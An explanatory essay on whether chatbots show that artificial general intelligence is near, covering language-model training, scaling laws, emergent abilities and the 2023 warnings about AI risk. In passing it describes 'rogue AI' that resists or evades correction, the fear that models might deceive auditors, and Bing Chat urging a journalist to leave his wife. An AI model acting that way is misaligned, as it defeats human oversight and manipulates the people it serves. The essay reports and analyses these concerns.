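# Whether chatbots are evidence that artificial general intelligence is close, and the fears of rogue AI built on them

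## The early chatbots and the argument from them to rogue AI

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Programmers have written chatbots since the 1960s, but the ones behind the present debate run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict which piece of text comes next. The best known, ChatGPT, went online on 30 November 2022. It could draft an essay, repair a computer program, translate a letter and handle follow-up questions, and many people who tried it concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was close. AGI means, roughly, an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Some also concluded that such a system might soon become a rogue AI, one that pursues goals its operators did not authorise and resists or evades correction. These are separate inferences, and informed people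 dispute both.

### How a chatbot is made

Engineers make a chatbot in two stages. They first train a language model to predict the next word in a passage from the words before it. (The "words" are often fragments of words.) At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the word that actually came next, and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside the network, so that the right word would have had a slightly higher probability. The goal is to minimize the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true next word. The value of −log p is near zero when the model confidently predicts the right word and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one. By 2023 developers were repeating this process over trillions of words. To write, the trained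 model picks a word according to its probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process with the longer text.

Training a model to predict text gives it some facts and common sense as well as grammar, according to *Language Models*, a guide for lay readers (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023). The guide reports that for many years researchers in the field more or less believed such training would yield little beyond smooth grammar. It gives the example of a sentence about the Declaration of Independence that breaks off just before the year of signing. "1501" is as grammatical as "1776", so a model that reliably prefers 1776 must hold a fact in some form. Similarly, a model that continues a sentence about a boy's birthday present with "happy" and not "angry" has a little common sense. Past a certain point, a model can predict text better only by picking up information about the world. But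 the training does not reward truth as such, and where the training text is sparse, the model produces fluent but false continuations, which people in the field call hallucinations.

After the first stage, a model is bad at conversation. Given a question, it may continue with four more, because many web pages are lists of questions. The second stage trains it to answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI, the company that made ChatGPT, developed the recipe and applied it to an older model, GPT-3, in three steps with the help of about 40 hired contractors.

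1. The contractors wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. From these rankings the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. They fitted the scores so that the probability of a contractor preferring answer A to answer B comes out as 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%.
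3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifted the language model towards answers with high scores. A penalty kept it from straying too far from the model of step 1, since a system that optimises a score hard enough tends to find answers that please the scorer and nobody else.

OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT with the same method, except that the trainers wrote whole conversations as data, playing both the user and the assistant.

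The second stage had a surprisingly large effect. The contractors preferred the answers of a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. At equal size they preferred the retrained model 85% of the time. This bears on what the public saw in November 2022. The models from which OpenAI made ChatGPT had finished their training early that year, so some of the leap that people felt that winter was probably a leap in how usable the answers were, with no new jump in underlying ability behind it. (The comparison only measures which answers people liked. It doesn't show that the small model knew more than the large one.)

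The contractors' tastes are also a narrow basis for training. Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and wrote that the method fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, not to "human values" at large. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it admitted that its trainers' liking for long, thorough-looking answers had made the model wordy, and that this part of the training had no source of truth to check the answers against.

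### From LaMDA to the Statement on AI Risk

The first of these chatbots to make headlines was LaMDA, which Google had not released to the public. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing it, told *The Washington Post* that it was sentient. Google rejected the claim and dismissed him the following month. Sentience, the capacity to feel, is different from general intelligence. But Lemoine was relying on conversations that read as if there were a person at the other end, and millions of people would soon have the same kind of evidence themselves.

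OpenAI released ChatGPT that November as a free "research preview", and Murray (2023) writes that more than 100 million people were using it by January 2023. In February Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot attached to its search engine. The chatbot soon produced messages urging a journalist to leave his wife. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, and little more than a week later researchers at Microsoft published a paper claiming that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI.

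The first collective alarm was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March 2023 that has gathered 31,810 signatures. The signatories, including Elon Musk, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They worried about propaganda, the automation of jobs, "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace people, and losing control of civilisation. They cited two papers about GPT-4, the "sparks" paper and OpenAI's own technical report, for the claim that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks".

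The second alarm came on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble in which the organisers explained that they kept the statement short because people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might open up discussion.

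A company head who warns that his product's successors could end the world is also advertising how powerful the product is. The suspicion that the warning was meant as advertising appeared immediately, for instance in the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023). This may be true of some of the executives who signed, but it is less likely of the many academics who did. A signatory's motive also doesn't settle whether the statement is true.

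### Three meanings of AGI

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight." In an interview for Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute explains that robots kept failing at simple physical jobs, so AGI came to mean cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Even within those limits, people use the term in at least three ways, and the ChatGPT of November 2022 fits some of them better than others.

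| Meaning of AGI | What a system has to do | ChatGPT at its release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's charter | Work with a high degree of autonomy and outperform people at most economically valuable work | Fails |
| Any cognitive task a human can do | Leave no kind of mental task that people manage and it does not | Fails |
| Breadth, whatever the level of skill | Attempt an open-ended range of tasks, well or badly | Passes |

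ChatGPT clearly failed to meet OpenAI's definition, because it did nothing until somebody typed, and then it produced text, some of it wrong. The "any cognitive task" definition is stricter, because a single lasting gap is enough to fail it, and OpenAI's launch post described several. For example, ChatGPT might reply that it did not know the answer to a question, but answer correctly when the question was slightly rephrased.

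The breadth definition has serious defenders, though people outside the field find it the strangest. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the science writer George Musser reports the case that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, makes for it. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were barely articulate, but a user could ask them for almost anything, including things nobody had trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas concludes that generality and skill are separate dimensions and that language models were general from the start. He and Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, argued in a 2023 essay that AGI was already here.

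In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind classed AI systems as narrow or general and graded their performance, in ascending order, as "emerging", "competent", "expert", "virtuoso" or "superhuman". They rated ChatGPT "emerging AGI", which means that it equals or slightly beats an unskilled person over a wide range of nonphysical tasks. This rating is more useful than a yes or no. But as Scientific American points out, the researchers didn't specify which tasks to use or how many separate a general system from a narrow one, so two people could apply the scheme to the same chatbot and disagree.

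Some scholars would drop the term "AGI" altogether. The psychologist Alison Gopnik holds that there is no such thing as general intelligence, in machines or in people, because different abilities trade off against each other. Young children, for example, are fast, flexible learners but bad long-term planners. Serrano and colleagues advise readers to treat "AGI" as a marketing device, like "luxurious" on a car, because no agreed test exists for it. That seems a good reason to ask what a speaker means by the word, as with OpenAI's suggestion in September 2026 that AGI may have arrived. It is a weaker reason to stop asking how close machines are to doing most of what people do, which is a real question whatever term is used.

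### The argument in four steps

The inference from chatbots to rogue AI, when someone spells it out, goes like this:

1. Chatbots do many things that people once thought required general intelligence.
2. So AGI is close.
3. AGI could escape human control.
4. So rogue AI is a near danger.

The argument works only if "AGI" means the same thing in steps 2 and 3. If it means a system with broad abilities, step 2 is true and even out of date, since AGI already existed by 2023. But step 3 then loses most of its plausibility, because a program that has the competence of an unskilled person and acts only when somebody types is not obviously able to escape from anything. If "AGI" has the meaning given in OpenAI's charter, step 3 becomes a serious worry, because a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most work might well be hard to stop. However, the ChatGPT of 2022 was far short of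 that, so step 2 would need a separate argument.

The two public warnings of 2023 rest on different parts of this argument, although people often mention them together. The pause letter makes nearly all of it. Its signatories reason from GPT-4's abilities to loss of control, and they wanted the pause to begin immediately. But they state step 2 tentatively (the nonhuman minds "might eventually" outsmart us), and some of the harms they list, such as propaganda, don't require AGI. The Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence, involves only something like step 3. It doesn't mention chatbots, AGI or any date, and in its press release the Center for AI Safety attributes the danger to "advanced, future AI systems". A researcher who thought ChatGPT was a dead end could therefore have signed it without contradiction.

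Step 2 can be false even if step 3 is true. Suppose that language models never lead to AGI and that somebody builds it in 2090 by another method. Step 2 would then be false and step 4 would lose its support, but whether people could keep control of that AGI would be as open a question as before. So showing that a chatbot can't plan or count doesn't answer the worry about control, and a good argument that AGI would be hard to control isn't evidence that it is coming soon.

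The move from step 1 to step 2 is a claim about evidence. An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when the claim is false. ChatGPT is therefore evidence that AGI is close if a fluent, wide-ranging, error-prone chatbot was more likely to appear in 2022 with AGI a few years off than with AGI many decades off. Someone who thinks it was about equally likely either way should not change their estimate at all, even if the conversations astonished them. Chess is the usual precedent. Playing it well once looked like a mark of general intelligence, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a machine built only for chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Such a win could come whether AGI was near or far, so it was weak evidence for either. A chatbot's range is far wider than Deep Blue's, and much of the disagreement is over how much difference that makes.

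## The case that early chatbots showed AGI to be close

People who saw the chatbots' range as decisive made two arguments. The first was that a language model, unlike Deep Blue, is already a general system, so the hardest part is over and the rest is improvement. The second was that language models were getting better along a curve that engineers could predict, and developers could pay to follow it much further. The arguments are independent, so someone could think GPT-4 was a narrow text machine and still find the curve alarming.

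### Tasks that nobody trained for

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig begin with earlier AI programs. MYCIN, written at Stanford in the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments, SYSTRAN translated text, and Deep Blue played chess. Later neural networks, such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, handled tasks that hand-written rules had failed at, but each still did only the task its engineers had chosen. On this view, even a network that learns fifty tasks at once is narrow, because people chose those fifty tasks in advance.

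The language models of 2023 had no such list. The essay credits them with breadth in topics, tasks, languages, media (text, images, sound), and what it calls instructability. The argument depends mostly on instructability. A user can describe a new task in the prompt, or show a few worked examples, and the model will attempt it without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. One of the essay's examples is a request for "equiantonyms", pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take". A model didn't need to be trained to produce equiantonyms, and probably none ever was.

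Agüera y Arcas and Norvig don't explain why training on text should have this result. The usual explanation is that predicting text well requires knowledge of the world beyond single facts such as the date of the Declaration of Independence. Take a story in which a cook tips ice cubes into a pan, lights the stove, and comes back ten minutes later to find the pan full of something. Unless it has memorised that story, a model that gives "water" a high probability must contain something that functions as knowledge that ice melts. Memorising can take a model only so far, because the number of possible stories is endless and the number of parameters isn't. In-context learning probably arises in much the same way. The web is full of lists and exercises whose first few entries set a pattern, and a model has to extract that pattern to predict the later entries well.

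With that premise added, the argument runs:

1. A system is narrow if it performs only the tasks that engineers trained it for, and general if it performs tasks that nobody foresaw.
2. Predicting varied text well takes knowledge of the world and the ability to pick up a new pattern from a few examples.
3. Language models predict varied text well, and they do in fact perform competently on tasks outside their training.
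4. What counts towards intelligence is what a system does. How it works inside is irrelevant.
5. So language models are general, and their mistakes are faults in a general system.

The fourth premise is a reply to critics such as the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that language models differ so deeply from human reasoners that their defects are incurable. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig consider two versions of this objection. The first is that nothing built this way should be called intelligent, whatever it can do. They reject this, arguing that if passing a test isn't enough, the test should be improved. The second is a prediction that nothing built this way will ever pass, which a model would disprove by passing.

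They concede a good deal about the mistakes. The models invent court cases and scholarly references and get simple sums wrong. Passing a bar exam shows less about a model than about a person, since developers may tune a model to that kind of question, while a person who passes can usually do many related things too. But people also have flaws, and the essay treats a system without any as a superintelligence, which is a different project. (The Microsoft researchers who wrote of "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 that March had claimed less. A spark is a beginning, whereas for Agüera y Arcas and Norvig the threshold already lay in the past.)

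These arguments don't yet show that AGI in a stronger sense, a system that does most human work reliably, was close. To support that claim, the essay compares GPT-4 to ENIAC, the computer of 1945. ENIAC was slow, unreliable and hard to use, but it was the first general-purpose electronic computer, and every computer since has been an improvement on it. If GPT-4 holds the same place in the development of AGI, the conceptual work is finished and the remaining work is engineering.

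The analogy is weaker than it looks. A machine with loops and conditional instructions can provably run any program that a later computer runs, given enough time and memory, so making computers faster and giving them more memory was enough. There is no comparable proof that a language model becomes reliable at everything people do if engineers keep improving it. The essay does cite a theoretical result that a neural network can approximate any computable function as closely as anyone likes, given examples of its inputs and outputs. This result guarantees very little about what training on web text will produce in practice. Some setting of the network's parameters may well do a lawyer's job perfectly, but the training procedure may never find it.

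### Marcus and Davis reply

About a week after the essay came out, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, replied in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023). They first object to the definition of AGI. Marcus had earlier written his own definition in consultation with two of the people who coined the term. He later worded it as intelligence that is "flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Because this definition requires reliability, a system that attempts everything but gets a lot of it wrong does not count as AGI at all.

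Marcus and Davis also dispute the premises in their reply, which matters more than a quarrel over a word. They flatly deny that the language models of 2023 could perform nearly any information task competently. The models could not reliably count, multiply five-digit numbers, work out who is whose cousin or follow the rules of chess. In tasks that involve only language, they could not write factual prose without making things up, or cross-examine a hostile witness. The failures at chess and arithmetic are stronger evidence, because the training text presumably explains both explicitly. Someone who can recite how a bishop moves but then moves it like a rook hasn't learned what the recitation suggests. These failures count directly against the idea that predicting text brings usable knowledge, or at least that it brings enough.

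They also question whether the tasks were new to the models. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how many law exams GPT-4 had trained on, so outsiders could not tell how much of its score came from recall. This was a serious gap in the case in 2023, because the people who said the models could do "tasks they were not trained for" had mostly not inspected the training data. The gap weakens the evidence from the exam results that made headlines more than the evidence from odd requests like the equiantonyms, where recall is an unlikely explanation.

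Other parts of the reply are weaker. Marcus and Davis point out that engineers designed graphics chips for video games and then found them useful for much else, and that this doesn't make the chips AGI. True, but somebody has to write a new program for each new use of a chip, and the whole point about language models is that a sentence in English will do. They also argue that nobody can say "the most important parts" of AGI are in place, because until someone reaches the finish line, nobody knows the route. That is a good objection to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig. It is just as good an objection to the next thing Marcus and Davis write, which is that AGI is more likely still a few paradigm shifts away. (They do give reasons for that guess. The models planned badly, and their inventions suggested that they kept no stable picture of the world.)

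So the argument from kind establishes something, but less than its title claims. The early chatbots had a breadth that no earlier program had, and anyone who had expected breadth to come last should have been surprised. Whether more of the same would also bring reliability is a separate question. Critics call it the first-step fallacy to assume that it would because the first step was so impressive. Neither side has changed its position much since. When an essay in Nature later made the claim again, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the essay confused high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world.

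### What a scaling law predicts

The argument from rate starts from measurements. By 2020 researchers had noticed that a language model's loss, the average of −log p that training pushes down, falls in a regular way as the model grows. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, worked this out in more detail at DeepMind. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens (words or word fragments), and fitted a formula to the losses:

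L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

| Symbol | What it stands for | Published value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L | The loss the formula predicts | |
| E | The loss of an ideal predictor, above zero because text is never fully predictable | 1.69 |
| N | The number of parameters in the model | |
| D | The number of tokens in the training run | |
| A, a | The size of the penalty for having too few parameters, and how fast it shrinks as N grows | 406.4, 0.34 |
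| B, b | The size of the penalty for too little training text, and how fast it shrinks as D grows | 410.7, 0.28 |

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the penalty for size is 406.4 divided by (70 billion)^0.34, or 0.083. The penalty for data is 410.7 divided by (1.4 trillion)^0.28, or 0.163. Adding the floor of 1.69 gives a loss of about 1.94. Making the model ten times larger divides the size penalty by 10^0.34, about 2.2. Training it on ten times as much text divides the data penalty by 10^0.28, about 1.9.

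| Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.038 | 0.163 | 1.89 |
| 70 billion | 14 trillion | 0.083 | 0.086 | 1.86 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

The drop from 1.94 to 1.81 removes half of the avoidable loss, meaning the loss above what an ideal predictor would have. A training run needs roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the last row takes a hundred times as much computation as the first. The model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the right next token rises only from 14.4% to 16.3%, but an ideal predictor would reach only 18.5%. Another hundredfold increase in computation would remove about half of the remaining avoidable loss.

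People were impressed less by the size of the gain than by a company's ability to predict it. Developers had been following earlier advice to use additional computation mostly to make models larger. With ten times the computation, they were advised to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that a model a quarter of the size, trained with the same computation on over four times as much text, would do better. (The published constants give a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for the smaller model, where lower is better.) They trained the smaller model, Chinchilla, and it beat both Gopher and GPT-3, which was also much larger, on a large range of tasks. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.5% correctly,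 more than 7 percentage points above Gopher.

The argument from the rate of progress became considerably stronger in 2022 with the finding that the largest language models had been trained on far too little text for their size. Developers could therefore improve them without new ideas or more spending.

The rule for dividing a budget follows from the formula. With the computation C = 6ND fixed, we can replace D with C/(6N) and find the N that makes L lowest. At that point, a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) goes on to derive that the best ratio of text to parameters is proportional to C^((a−b)/(a+b)). If a and b are about equal, the exponent is about zero, and the best ratio stays nearly the same however large the budget gets.

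The published constants fail this check. For Chinchilla the two sides come out at 0.028 and 0.046, which would imply that its makers should have used far more text than they did. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart, refitted the formula and got different constants. The published constants were off because Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded their numbers too coarsely and their fitting program had stopped too early, as they later confirmed. With the new constants both sides are about 0.028, so Chinchilla was close to the best use of its budget.

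The correction doesn't change the advice, but it does change the forecast. The refitted formula predicts that loss falls from 1.97 for the 70-billion-parameter model to 1.89 for the larger one, a smaller drop than the published formula predicts. It also raises the floor, the lowest loss any model could reach, from 1.69 to 1.82. The published constants predict a loss of 1.81 for the larger model, which is slightly below the refitted floor. Nobody in 2022 knew how much room for improvement was left, even in loss, the only quantity the law describes.

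Another reason for doubt is that the table extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The largest fixed budget Hoffmann and colleagues used was 3 × 10^21 operations, and the last row of the table needs nearly 20,000 times that. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed a slight bend in their data, which makes projections from very small models differ from those based on larger ones, but they left it for later work. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula describes the original data well when fitted to all of it, but its predictions get worse as the gap in computation widens between the runs used to fit it and the runs it predicts. The formula is therefore more reliable for predicting the next model than one several generations later.

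### From loss to abilities

Even if the curve held exactly, it would predict only a model's loss. The fears are about what a model can do, and the formula doesn't predict whether it can write a working program, plan a week or deceive an auditor.

Loss and ability can be only loosely related. If one token in 10,000 depends on some hard piece of reasoning, a model that goes from giving the right token a 1% chance at those places to giving it 90% lowers its average loss by log(90)/10,000, or 0.00045. The model has gone from useless to good at that reasoning, but the change in loss is tiny next to the 0.12 in the worked example. A model could gain hundreds of such abilities as its loss falls from 1.94 to 1.81, or the whole improvement could come from better guesses about spelling and house style. Chinchilla's exam results suggest that lower loss and wider ability do tend to come together, but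 this link is known from observation and can't be derived from the formula.

There is also no known value of the loss that corresponds to human-level ability. People are not especially good at predicting the next word of an arbitrary web page, and a model might surpass them at it long before or long after it could do a person's job.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues pointed out that on some tasks small models scored close to nothing, slightly bigger ones did no better, and then scores rose sharply at a certain size. The researchers called such abilities emergent, meaning that larger models have them, smaller ones lack them, and nobody could have predicted them by extending the small models' results. This gave people worried about AGI another reason for concern, because the next model might gain an important ability without warning.

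Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps may come from how the tests are scored. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig illustrate this point with sums on five-digit numbers. If only a completely correct answer earns credit, small models fail everything and large ones suddenly succeed. If the test includes easier sums and each correct digit earns credit, scores climb gradually.

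The effect is easy to reproduce. Suppose an answer takes ten steps, any error makes it wrong, and errors are independent. The chance of a correct answer is then the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Chance that all ten steps are right |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Somebody who looks only at finished answers sees next to nothing happen while the accuracy per step climbs from 50% to 70%, and then sees failure turn into success between 90% and 99%. No new faculty has appeared at any point. (Real models don't behave quite like this. Their mistakes cluster, and a model that checks its work can recover from a slip.)

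Agüera y Arcas and Norvig find this reassuring because it casts doubt on the idea that superintelligent abilities could "emerge" overnight. It is only partly reassuring, because someone who needs a correct tax return gets no benefit from partial credit. For that person, the move from 35% to 90% is a real jump, even if the individual steps improved smoothly. The smooth curve helps with forecasting only if someone measures those steps, and in 2022 most published scores were for whole answers.

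The same arithmetic makes the failures critics cite most hard to interpret. Multiplying two five-digit numbers by the school method takes 25 single-digit products before any addition. A model that gets each product right 90% of the time will get all 25 right in 7% of cases, and one at 99% will do so in 78%. So we can't tell from the final score whether a model that fails at long multiplication is one modest improvement away from succeeding or has no grasp of the procedure. The improvement is not necessarily easy, since going from 90% to 99% means removing nine errors out of ten, and a 99% model would still fail a task of a hundred steps nearly two times in three.

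### Pinker and Aaronson on extrapolation

Five months before ChatGPT appeared, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson debated how far such trends can be extended, with GPT-3 as their main example. Aaronson published the exchange as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022).

Pinker thought the question of whether larger models would "get us to" AGI was badly posed, because he didn't think there was any such place to get to. He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A strategy that is smart for winning a basketball game is stupid for losing it on purpose, so he held that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expected engineers to produce "better and better gadgets", each good at its own job. He thought GPT-3 was superb at continuing text, but that people use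 language mainly to express intentions and recognise them in others. He admitted that the model had refuted his own intuitions about what a large network could do, but argued that being astonished by a machine doesn't show where it leads.

Aaronson granted that he had no definition of general intelligence and said he didn't need one. He described a machine that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would produce special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. With sped-up copies of John von Neumann and Jane Austen as well, there would soon be little intellectual work left for anybody else. If brains are physical systems that compute, such a machine is possible in principle. Whether anyone can build it is then an engineering question, which Aaronson said he couldn't answer. He wrote that a person could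 consistently believe that all of AI so far had covered 0% of the distance to it.

Pinker objected that a thousandfold speed-up would barely help a search through all possible theories, because their number grows exponentially with their complexity, and that science also has to wait for experiments. Aaronson answered the first part well: the imagined machine already has Einstein's talent for finding short cuts through that search before it is sped up. The need for experiments does limit how fast such a machine could change the world, but it is no reason to think the machine is far off.

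Aaronson and Pinker returned to the subject a month later, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* Pinker compares "superintelligence" to the "superpowers" of comic books. Anybody can imagine Superman, and steroids do make people stronger, but no dose of steroids will produce Superman. Aaronson's best reply is about the computer. A sceptic in the 19th century could have mocked the idea of one device that played music, kept a calendar, ordered food and did difficult sums, as if a single "superpower" lay behind them all. The sceptic would have been right that each task was hard, but one device now does them all. Pinker also cites overoptimistic predictions, including the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner that people expected in the 1960s and the self-driving car, which he had once thought would be an easy win for machines.

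Aaronson has the stronger argument about whether AGI is possible, but on whether it was near, he mostly offered a warning about attitudes. He recalled that in February 2020, sensible people looked at the exponential growth of COVID cases and explained why the obvious extrapolation must be wrong. In March they were preparing for the outcome they had dismissed. In this analogy, he placed his own attitude toward AGI at about 26 February.

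The comparison leaves out what made the epidemic predictable. Epidemiologists were counting infected people, which was the very thing they feared, and they knew how each case produced more. With language models, researchers measured loss but the fear was about general ability, and the connection between the two was a guess. Infections also multiplied on their own, whereas a scaling law has diminishing returns, with each halving of the avoidable loss taking about a hundred times more computation than the last. Rapid progress along it needs exponential growth in money and hardware, which did happen for some years but depended on investors and chip factories.

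### Why Hinton shortened his estimate

In the spring of 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, became the best-known convert to the argument from rate. According to MIT Sloan, he had long thought that computer models were less powerful than the brain. He told CBS in March that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years. He now thought it might arrive in "20 years or less" and would no longer completely rule out five, according to the transcript in *CBS interview with Geoffrey Hinton published March 25th, 2023*. By early May he had left Google to speak freely, and Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether these systems would become more intelligent than people.

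Hinton's reason, which he gave to the BBC and Fortune (2023) also reported, was that copies of a neural network can share what they learn. Because two copies have the same parameters, engineers can train each on different text and then apply both sets of adjustments to both copies, so that each gains what the other has learned. A person who has spent ten years learning surgery can pass it on only through words and demonstrations, and the pupil needs years too. Hinton compared the copies to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever one of them has learned, and said this was how chatbots could know so much more than any one person.

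GPT-3 needed half a trillion words of training text, which Pinker estimated at about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while a child learns to talk fairly well in three years. Pinker took this as a sign that the model doesn't learn language as people do, and he was surely right. Hinton sees the same difference as an advantage, because a system that can spread its learning over thousands of copies doesn't need to learn quickly.

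The argument is incomplete as a reason for shortening a forecast, though. Engineers could copy a network's parameters decades before 2023, so copying can't explain why Hinton's estimate changed. Copying could give a network a great deal of knowledge, but that doesn't mean the network could plan or reason well with it. Presumably Hinton had changed his opinion of how much these networks learn from what they read, and the evidence for that was the chatbots themselves. His change of mind still deserves some weight, since few people knew the technology better and he had no obvious wish to think ill of his life's work. But because it rests partly on the chatbots' performance, someone who has already counted that performance shouldn't also give Hinton's reaction full weight.

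## The case that language models stop short of AGI

Critics of the arguments from range and rate disagree about how much is wrong with them. Some say only that impressive early progress doesn't show how far away AGI is. Others think that language models lack something AGI needs, or that predicting text is the wrong way to build it, and a few think that no computer will ever have general intelligence. The stronger claims need more evidence. The claims also have different consequences, since someone can think language models won't lead to AGI and still expect it soon by another route.

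### Ladders, trees and first steps

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel complained that AI researchers kept committing a "first-step fallacy", assuming after some early success that the final goal lay further along the same path. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up the term. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, describes Dreyfus's objection that researchers imagined a continuum from their first programs to AI, and so counted even trivial improvements as progress. She also quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon.

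Mitchell lists four fallacies that she thinks make people overconfident about AI. The first is that narrow AI lies on a continuum with general intelligence, and the history she recounts gives her some support. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In the 1980s companies invested in expert systems, programs made of rules that specialists had written down. These failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists also relied on common sense that they had never thought to write down. According to Mitchell, common sense has always been the "unexpected obstacle" on the supposed continuum.

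But some first steps do lead to the goal. In March 1926 Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket, which rose 41 feet, less than a monkey can climb. Forty-three years later a rocket took people to the moon. An onlooker in 1926 could not have told from the heights which method could reach the moon, but a physicist could. A climber can go no higher than the tree, while a rocket moves by throwing its exhaust backwards, so it doesn't need air to push against. A known equation gives the speed it gains from the speed of the exhaust and the share of its weight that is fuel.

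Extrapolating from a first step is sound when people know why the step worked and can show that the same cause will keep working as far as they need it to. Language models meet this standard only partly. Their developers have the scaling law, but it predicts loss (a model's error in predicting text), not the ability to do a lawyer's job.

Without such a theory, the best evidence is whether the obstacles that critics name in advance are overcome. If the current approach can lead to AGI, developers should overcome them with roughly the same method; otherwise, systems will improve while the obstacles remain. Bar-Hillel's favourite obstacle has been overcome. In 1960 he argued that no program could reliably translate "the box was in the pen", because the translator has to know that a toy box fits inside a playpen and not inside a writing pen. Language models now handle such sentences routinely,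 without anyone having entered the sizes of boxes by hand.

Bergstrom and West, in *The First-Step Fallacy*, a lesson for students from early 2025, apply the objection to language models and name several obstacles, which makes their version easy to check. They mock the optimist who says that language models can't do mathematics yet but will only get better. The optimist was right about that. Mowshowitz, in *AI #189*, reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, at an average cost of three hours of computing per question. (OpenAI has warned that the results without machine-checked proofs could contain errors.)

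Bergstrom and West also expected trouble once models began to train on text that other models had written. They compare this to photocopying a page of *The Hobbit*, then copying the copy, a hundred times over, until only static is left. Developers now train on such text deliberately, but unlike a photocopier they can discard the bad copies. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, credits large amounts of synthetic reasoning text with bringing models 80% of the way to their final state before reinforcement learning starts. He was speaking in a conversation among AI researchers that 张 (Zhang) summarises for Chinese readers in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*. The worry still has some basis. In the same conversation John Schulman, who led the work on training from human feedback that produced ChatGPT, complained that open models all write like Anthropic's Claude because so many developers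 train them on its output.

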